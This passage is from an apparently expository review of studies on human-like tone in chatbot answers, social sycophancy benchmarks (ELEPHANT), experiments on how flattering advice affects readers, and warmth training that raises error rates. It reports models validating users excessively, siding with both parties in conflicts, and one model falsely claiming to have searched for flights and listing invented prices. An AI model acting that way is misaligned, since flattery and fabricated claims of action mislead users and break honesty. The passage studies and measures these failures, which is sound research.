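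The scoring method may explain more. RewardBench normally scores a DPO model by how much training has changed the probability of each answer, using the ratio in the formula above. This method cannot rank answers for the base model, because its ratio to itself is always 1. Lambert and colleagues tested a larger Llama 3 model by asking it to judge the answers. Cheng and colleagues do not say which method they used. If they asked the base model to judge but used ratios for the others, the rise from 0.65 to 0.70 partly reflects the change of method. Ratios can also penalize long answers, because small drops in probability add up over many tokens, and GPT-4 Turbo usually writes much more than Alpaca.

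The choice of training settings is another reason for caution. Cheng and colleagues tried three numbers of training pairs and five thresholds for the difference in HumT within a pair. These are the overall RewardBench scores:

| Training pairs | Over 0 | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.15 | Over 0.2 | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
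| 2,000 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The researchers chose the version with 500 pairs and no minimum difference partly because it did best on RewardBench, so its score probably overstates how well the method works. Only four of the 15 versions beat the base model's score of 0.65, and the worst scored at chance level. With no minimum difference, going from 500 to 1,000 pairs lowered the score by 0.08, more than twice the reported gap between DumT and the control. The researchers suggest that requiring a larger difference hurts performance because it leaves less varied training data.

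Even a reliable RewardBench score would be weak evidence of how well DumT writes, because ranking two given answers is a different task from producing one. Lambert and colleagues did not test whether a high score predicts usefulness in training, leaving that to later work. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder benchmark, on which models score about 20 points lower. They found that training with the top-ranked reward model does not guarantee a good language model.

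RewardBench does not establish that DumT preserves performance. One version kept its overall ranking score, but its scores on individual subsets changed sharply, and most other versions did worse than the model they started from. A direct test would compare how many of the same problems DumT and the base model each solve correctly.

### What people thought of DumT's answers

Cheng and colleagues asked people to compare the two models' answers. They recruited 492 participants in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, for a pilot in December 2024 and the full study in February 2025. Each participant compared five pairs of answers, shown in random order. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. The study used 500 test prompts for which DumT's answer scored at least 0.02 lower on HumT than the other model's. Only about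 30 percent of the test prompts met this condition.

DumT won on 40 percent of the prompts and the base model on 36 percent, which is not a significant difference. With 500 prompts, the margin of error on the 4-point gap is about 8 points, so the result is consistent with a modest preference for DumT or a slight one for the base model. DumT's lead was largest on prompts from PRISM (44 to 35 percent) and smallest on those from UltraFeedback (38 to 37 percent).

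The difference was not significant, so this study does not replicate the finding that people prefer less human-like answers, although the paper describes it as a replication in a controlled setting. The result does suggest that people did not strongly dislike the plainer answers, which is useful to a developer who wants to reduce human-like tone for other reasons. The study did not cover the 70 percent of test prompts where the tone hardly changed or became more human-like, so it cannot show that DumT's answers are as good in general.

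Participants' comments show why they were divided. People who chose the base model called it "friendly", "personable" and "engaging". One preferred its answer about the history of computer processors, which opened by praising the question, because it was "more human and friendly". But another complained of "bestie vibes" when the base model described a question about why the sky is blue as great.

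Some participants objected when a model claimed to have feelings. When a parent asked how to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family, the base model began by saying how sorry it was. One participant disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things". Other participants found DumT's answers less wordy or more informative. When asked for thoughts on abortion, the base model said it was not a medical professional and asked for the user's view, while DumT outlined the debate. The less human-like answer was also more useful, as in the preference datasets.

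Making an answer sound less human did not always make it more honest. When a user asked for the cheapest flight from Rome to Vienna, the base model wrote that it would be happy to help and would use a flight search engine. DumT dropped the greeting but wrote "I've searched for the cheapest flights" and listed prices. Llama 3 cannot search the web by itself, so unless the researchers had connected it to a search tool, DumT made up both the search and the prices. The participant preferred DumT's answer because it was shorter.

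### Asking for a less human-like answer

A simpler approach is to ask a model to change the tone. Of the prompts they tried, Cheng and colleagues had the most success asking GPT-4o to make a text "less human-like but still natural", but the rewrites did not significantly lower the average HumT score. Many changed only single words, such as turning "A great choice!" into "Good selection!", whereas DumT left out the compliment and began with the book in question. Other rewrites were stiff or too formal. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers report that people in another Prolific study disliked such rewrites for sounding "mechanical" or "robotic".

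HumT and DumT suggests that mentioning human-likeness in a prompt may make a model imitate a stereotypical robot. If so, a more specific instruction, such as to leave out greetings, compliments and claims of emotion, might work better. The paper gives no results for such a prompt, so its case for training over prompting is incomplete.

### Rewriting answers by hand

For *Dehumanizing Machines*, a companion paper at the same conference, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) recruited 350 people in the United States and gave each of them four answers from language models. Participants highlighted the parts that seemed human-like, explained why, and rewrote the answers to sound less human. The researchers combined these edits with suggestions from 20 earlier papers and sorted them into 28 types, 15 of which came only from the participants.

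Many of the edits removed features that HumT picks up, such as "I", pleasantries, sympathy and customer-service phrases. Participants also removed claims to opinions, memories and physical experiences, and added sources or a statement that the speaker was an AI. They corrected mistakes, because errors seemed human to them. Some cut information the user had not requested, because explaining too much gave the impression of thought. This conflicts with the DumT study, where some people preferred the less human-like answer for its extra detail.

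Expressing doubt can make an answer sound more or less human-like, depending on the content. When a model answered a question about small dogs with "Maybe corgi? Probably Chihuahua", removing the doubt made it sound less like someone thinking aloud. Another model's answer described improving the world as the real goal of its life. A participant added doubt by attributing the idea to "some people", which made the answer less human-like because the model no longer seemed to have a goal of its own. But adding doubt to a plain fact, as in "It seems that Lusaka is the capital of Zambia", would make the model sound like a hesitant person.

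Saying that the speaker is an AI can also backfire. One participant changed a model's claim to have been a teenager from 2008 to 2012 to "a young AI", which still implies a childhood. Another expanded "I am not dumb" with a reference to machine learning and the boast "I have amassed great intelligence", which sounds more human than the original. An edit therefore has to address what the sentence claims, which a rule that inserts or deletes certain phrases everywhere would not do.

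Cheng and colleagues offer the 28 types as a starting point for experiments. They found 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's output, but only five had tested whether the changes made it seem less human.

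## From human-like tone to sycophancy

In May 2025, three months after the first HumT preprint, its three authors and three other researchers released *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025). It introduced ELEPHANT, a benchmark that measures how much chatbots flatter people who ask for advice. Earlier tests of sycophancy had mostly checked whether a model agrees with a stated falsehood, such as that Nice is the capital of France. But people who ask for advice seldom state a belief that can be checked. They describe a quarrel or a plan, and a model can flatter them by taking their side.

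For the current version, *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models. They build on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image people want to keep up in front of others. A model is socially sycophantic if it protects the user's face excessively, either by affirming the user or by not challenging them. The benchmark covers four forms of social sycophancy. For three of them, the researchers compared models' answers to 3,027 advice questions with people's answers. They did not use HumT. GPT-4o labelled each answer, and its labels matched the majority view of three expert annotators at least 83 percent of the time.

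| Form | What the answer does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Reassures users that their feelings or views are right | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | Hedges or makes vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Framing | Accepts the assumptions in the question | 88% | 60% |

These gaps depend partly on who the people were. Most were Reddit users with top-voted comments, and the rest included professional advice columnists. Blunt advice does well on Reddit and in advice columns, while a friend would probably offer more reassurance.

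The fourth form, moral sycophancy, means siding with the user whichever side of a conflict the user is on. The researchers tested this with 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide whether they were at fault. In each post, the readers had cleared the poster. GPT-4o retold the story from the other party's point of view, and each model judged both versions. On average, the models cleared both parties in 48 percent of conflicts. The rate was 15 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 68 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model that DumT starts from. This result doesn't depend on how blunt Reddit users are, although a reasonable judge might clear both parties in some conflicts.

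### What preference data reward

ELEPHANT looks for a cause in four of the five preference datasets used in the HumT study. Among answers to advice questions in PRISM, LMSys and UltraFeedback, 38 percent of the preferred answers validated the user, compared with 33 percent of the rejected ones, and 58 percent of the preferred answers were indirect, compared with 54 percent. In 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, the gaps were 1 percentage point for validation and 6 for indirectness. All four differences were significant, but there was no significant difference in framing. Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference training rewards social sycophancy.

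The same datasets therefore contain slight preferences both for answers that sound less human and for answers that reassure the user. As with HumT, comparing averages cannot show that reassurance caused the preference. Longer answers, for instance, have more room for a reassuring sentence. The samples also differ, since the HumT comparison covered all topics and most of the ELEPHANT figures above come from advice alone.

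The researchers also used DPO, the method behind DumT, to make Llama 3 less sycophantic. The ELEPHANT training pairs favored an affirming answer where a human adviser had affirmed the user and a non-affirming one where the human had not, whereas DumT's pairs all favor the same quality. Training against validation reduced how often the model validated users on advice questions, from 59 points above the human rate to 12 points below it. Training against framing had little effect (30 points above the human rate before, 32 after).

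Training the model to avoid validation, such as reassuring phrases, also made it less likely to accept users' assumptions. On Reddit posts where readers had blamed the poster, its framing score fell from 35 to 23 points above the human rate.

### Changing content and style separately

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how sycophantic advice affects its readers. *Science* published the study in March 2026. The October 2025 preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has the same title but one fewer experiment. It cites AnthroScore but not HumT, so its connection to the work on tone is an inference from the shared authors and similar question.

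They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general advice questions, the models did so in about 87 percent of the answers that took a clear side, more than twice the 39 percent for people. The *Science* paper describes such gaps as "49% more often" on average, but the 49 is a difference in percentage points.

The experiment most relevant to HumT varied content and style independently. Each of 804 participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit disputes, then read one reply from an AI. Reddit users had decided against the poster in all four disputes, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster, so the researchers used its replies as the sycophantic ones. They then had GPT-4o write critical replies in the same style, based on Reddit users' arguments, and rewrite both kinds in the tone of a close friend without changing the content.

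In one dispute, a man told his family about his wife's pregnancy three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. The machine-like sycophantic reply begins "You're not in the wrong", and the friendly one begins "Hey there, you're definitely not in the wrong." The machine-like critical reply says he showed "a lack of consideration". The friendly critical reply also says he was wrong, but ends with "I'm here for you" and a heart.

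The researchers fitted this equation to each rating:

$$\text{rating}=a+b_1S+b_2F+b_3SF$$

Here *S* is 1 for a sycophantic reply and 0 for a critical one, and *F* is 1 for a friendly reply and 0 for a machine-like one. So $b_1$ is the effect of sycophancy in the machine-like style, $b_2$ is the effect of friendliness on a critical reply, and $b_3$ is how much the effect of sycophancy changes when the style is friendly. The coefficients in the preprint are in points on scales from 1 to 7 (0 to 7 for trust):

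| Rating | Sycophancy ($b_1$) | Friendliness ($b_2$) | Interaction ($b_3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right the participant felt | 2.07 | 0.15 | −0.07 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | 0.12 | −0.21 |
| Intention to use the AI again | 0.83 | 0.23 | −0.57 |
| Quality of the reply | 0.64 | 0.26 | −0.42 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | 0.47 | 0.16 | −0.38 |
| Trust in the AI's morals | 0.61 | 0.41 | −0.63 |

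The verdict had a large effect on how people saw the dispute. Those who read a sycophantic reply rated themselves about 2 points more in the right and were less willing to apologize or change. Style had no significant effect on either judgment. The 95 percent interval for the effect of a friendly style on feeling right runs from −0.16 to 0.47, so a small effect is possible, but the verdict's effect is several times larger. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing the style is unlikely to prevent the harm.

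Style did affect how people saw the AI. In the machine-like style, sycophancy raised moral trust by 0.61 points. In the friendly style, its effect was 0.63 points lower, which left it near zero (−0.02). People trusted the critical reply more when it was friendly, and the sycophantic reply slightly less. Sycophancy also had a smaller effect on people's intention to return in the friendly style (0.26, compared with 0.83). One possible reason is that criticism from a friendly adviser seems caring while praise seems insincere, but the experiment did not test this.

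The *Science* version corrects for the number of outcomes tested, and only the interaction for moral trust remains significant. The preprint had also reported a significant effect on intention to return. The *Science* version gives the interaction for moral trust as −0.57, but with the interval that the preprint gives for intention to return, so the preprint's −0.63 is probably the right figure.

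The rewriting changed some of the content as well as the tone. In the pregnancy case, the machine-like criticism suggests that the man's insensitivity may be why his sister-in-law isn't close to the family. The friendly version leaves this out and says his news "might have felt a bit insensitive". The machine-like sycophantic reply also isn't emotionally neutral, since it calls his wish to share the news understandable. So the experiment compares a chatty way of reassuring someone with a more formal one.

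### Who seems to be speaking

The experiment added for *Science* varied the apparent source instead. All 801 participants read machine-like replies, but the researchers told half of them that a person had written theirs. That half rated the reply's quality higher and trusted its source more, with moral trust 1.09 points higher. But sycophancy affected participants' views of the dispute about equally in both groups, so telling users that an answer comes from an AI would do little to protect them from sycophancy.

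In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version was instructed to consider the user's actions justified, and the other to consider them unacceptable. Both were instructed to be polite and empathic. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the sycophantic version felt 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to make amends than those who had talked to the other version. They also rated the quality of its answers 0.46 points higher.

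These experiments compare approval with disapproval, so they cannot show how much either one changed what people would have thought without advice. Criticism may have caused some of the difference by making people doubt themselves. The researchers considered a neutral version but found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), of the University of Oxford, used SocioT directly in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, released in July 2025. *Nature* published the study in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Ibrahim also co-wrote the ELEPHANT paper.

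The researchers took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations with chatbots and rewrote each answer to sound warmer while keeping its content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers and used SocioT's warmth score to track the models' warmth during training. Warmth rose most during the first two passes through the data, so they tested the models after the second pass.

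They then asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with increases ranging from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The gap between warm and original models was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which must describe the worse cases, because the average increase was below 10 points on all four tests.

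Several checks suggest that warmth caused the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. Their answers were shorter, but accounting for length only reduced the average gap to 7 points. In the most telling check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style. Across the test conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Instructing the two models to be warm, instead of training them to be, also increased errors, though less consistently.

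This finding is compatible with the advice experiment, where a friendly tone had little effect on people's judgments, because the two studies changed different things. Cheng and colleagues fixed the verdict before varying the tone, so the tone could not affect the verdict. Ibrahim and colleagues changed the models and then asked new questions, so warmth could affect what the models said. The training answers kept their original content, but the models still answered differently after training. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften the truth to protect a relationship. A model may have learned from human writing that warmth and agreement go together, but this explanation is untested.

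A company that wants a friendlier chatbot usually trains or instructs the model, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, rather than rewriting finished answers. The finding that style barely affects readers' judgments therefore doesn't guarantee that a friendlier model will give the same advice.

The cold models also raise the question of whether making a model less human-like with DumT would make it less sycophantic. The warmth study can't show whether it would, because warmth and human-like tone are only moderately correlated in chatbots' answers.

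### Other work in 2026

In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) applied HumT and SocioT to requests for a moral verdict. They argue that users who ask a chatbot "Was I wrong?" already treat it as something that can hold values, even if they don't think of it as human. They had GPT-4.1 Mini write 690 such requests about everyday conflicts and collected answers from four models.

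All four models had positive average scores for human-like tone, warmth and social closeness. Ayad and Mitra take this as a sign of human-like style, but that interpretation depends on where zero lies, which is unclear from HumT's printed formula. Comparisons between the models are safer. GPT-4.1 Mini scored highest on all three measures and Gemini 2.5 Flash lowest. Yet Gemini used first-person words such as "I" or "we" in 84 percent of its answers, against 12 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini. HumT may have missed many of these words because it scores only the first 300 characters.

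Gemini had the least human-like tone but most often took on the human role of judge, giving an explicit verdict in 65 percent of its answers. The other three models more often discussed the situation without deciding who was wrong, and none of the four refused. Ayad and Mitra scored whether a model gave a verdict, not whether it favored the user, so their results do not show which model was most sycophantic. They also caution that HumT and SocioT assume a human style is friendly and warm, and may overlook people who are cold or rude.

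Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran ELEPHANT on four newer systems: ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They compared the websites that ordinary users see with the programming interfaces that researchers normally test. The websites were generally more sycophantic. The one large exception was DeepSeek, which cleared both parties to a conflict in 43 percent of cases on its website but 82 percent through the programming interface. Klem and Peters suggest, citing the warmth study, that companies instruct their consumer products to be warm. They could not see or vary those instructions, so this remains a hypothesis.

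### Why people can prefer answers that are both plain and flattering

People often choose the less human-like of two answers, yet they rate sycophantic answers higher. These preferences are compatible because sycophancy depends on how an answer treats the user's actions and beliefs, whatever its tone. The replies about the pregnancy announcement include all four combinations of tone and verdict.

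The coefficients from that experiment even suggest that readers responded slightly better to flattery when it did not sound like a friend. For a sycophantic reply, the effect of friendliness is $b_2+b_3$, which is −0.16 for quality, −0.34 for intention to return and −0.22 for each kind of trust. These sums are all negative, but they are small, and Cheng and colleagues do not test them for significance.

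A plain tone may make flattery more convincing by making it seem impartial. In the live conversations, 7 percent of people who talked to the sycophantic model described it as objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8 percent for the critical one. In the experiment on the apparent source, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not vary how objective the adviser seemed.

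An answer can also affirm a user without praising them. In an example from the first version of ELEPHANT, a longboarder who has had a couple of bad falls and nearly been hit by a car asks how to become more fearless. A human adviser replies that the fear is healthy and worth keeping, while GPT-4o offers strategies for rebuilding confidence. Removing any greeting, sympathy or "I" from GPT-4o's answer would probably lower its HumT score, but the answer would still treat the fear as the problem.
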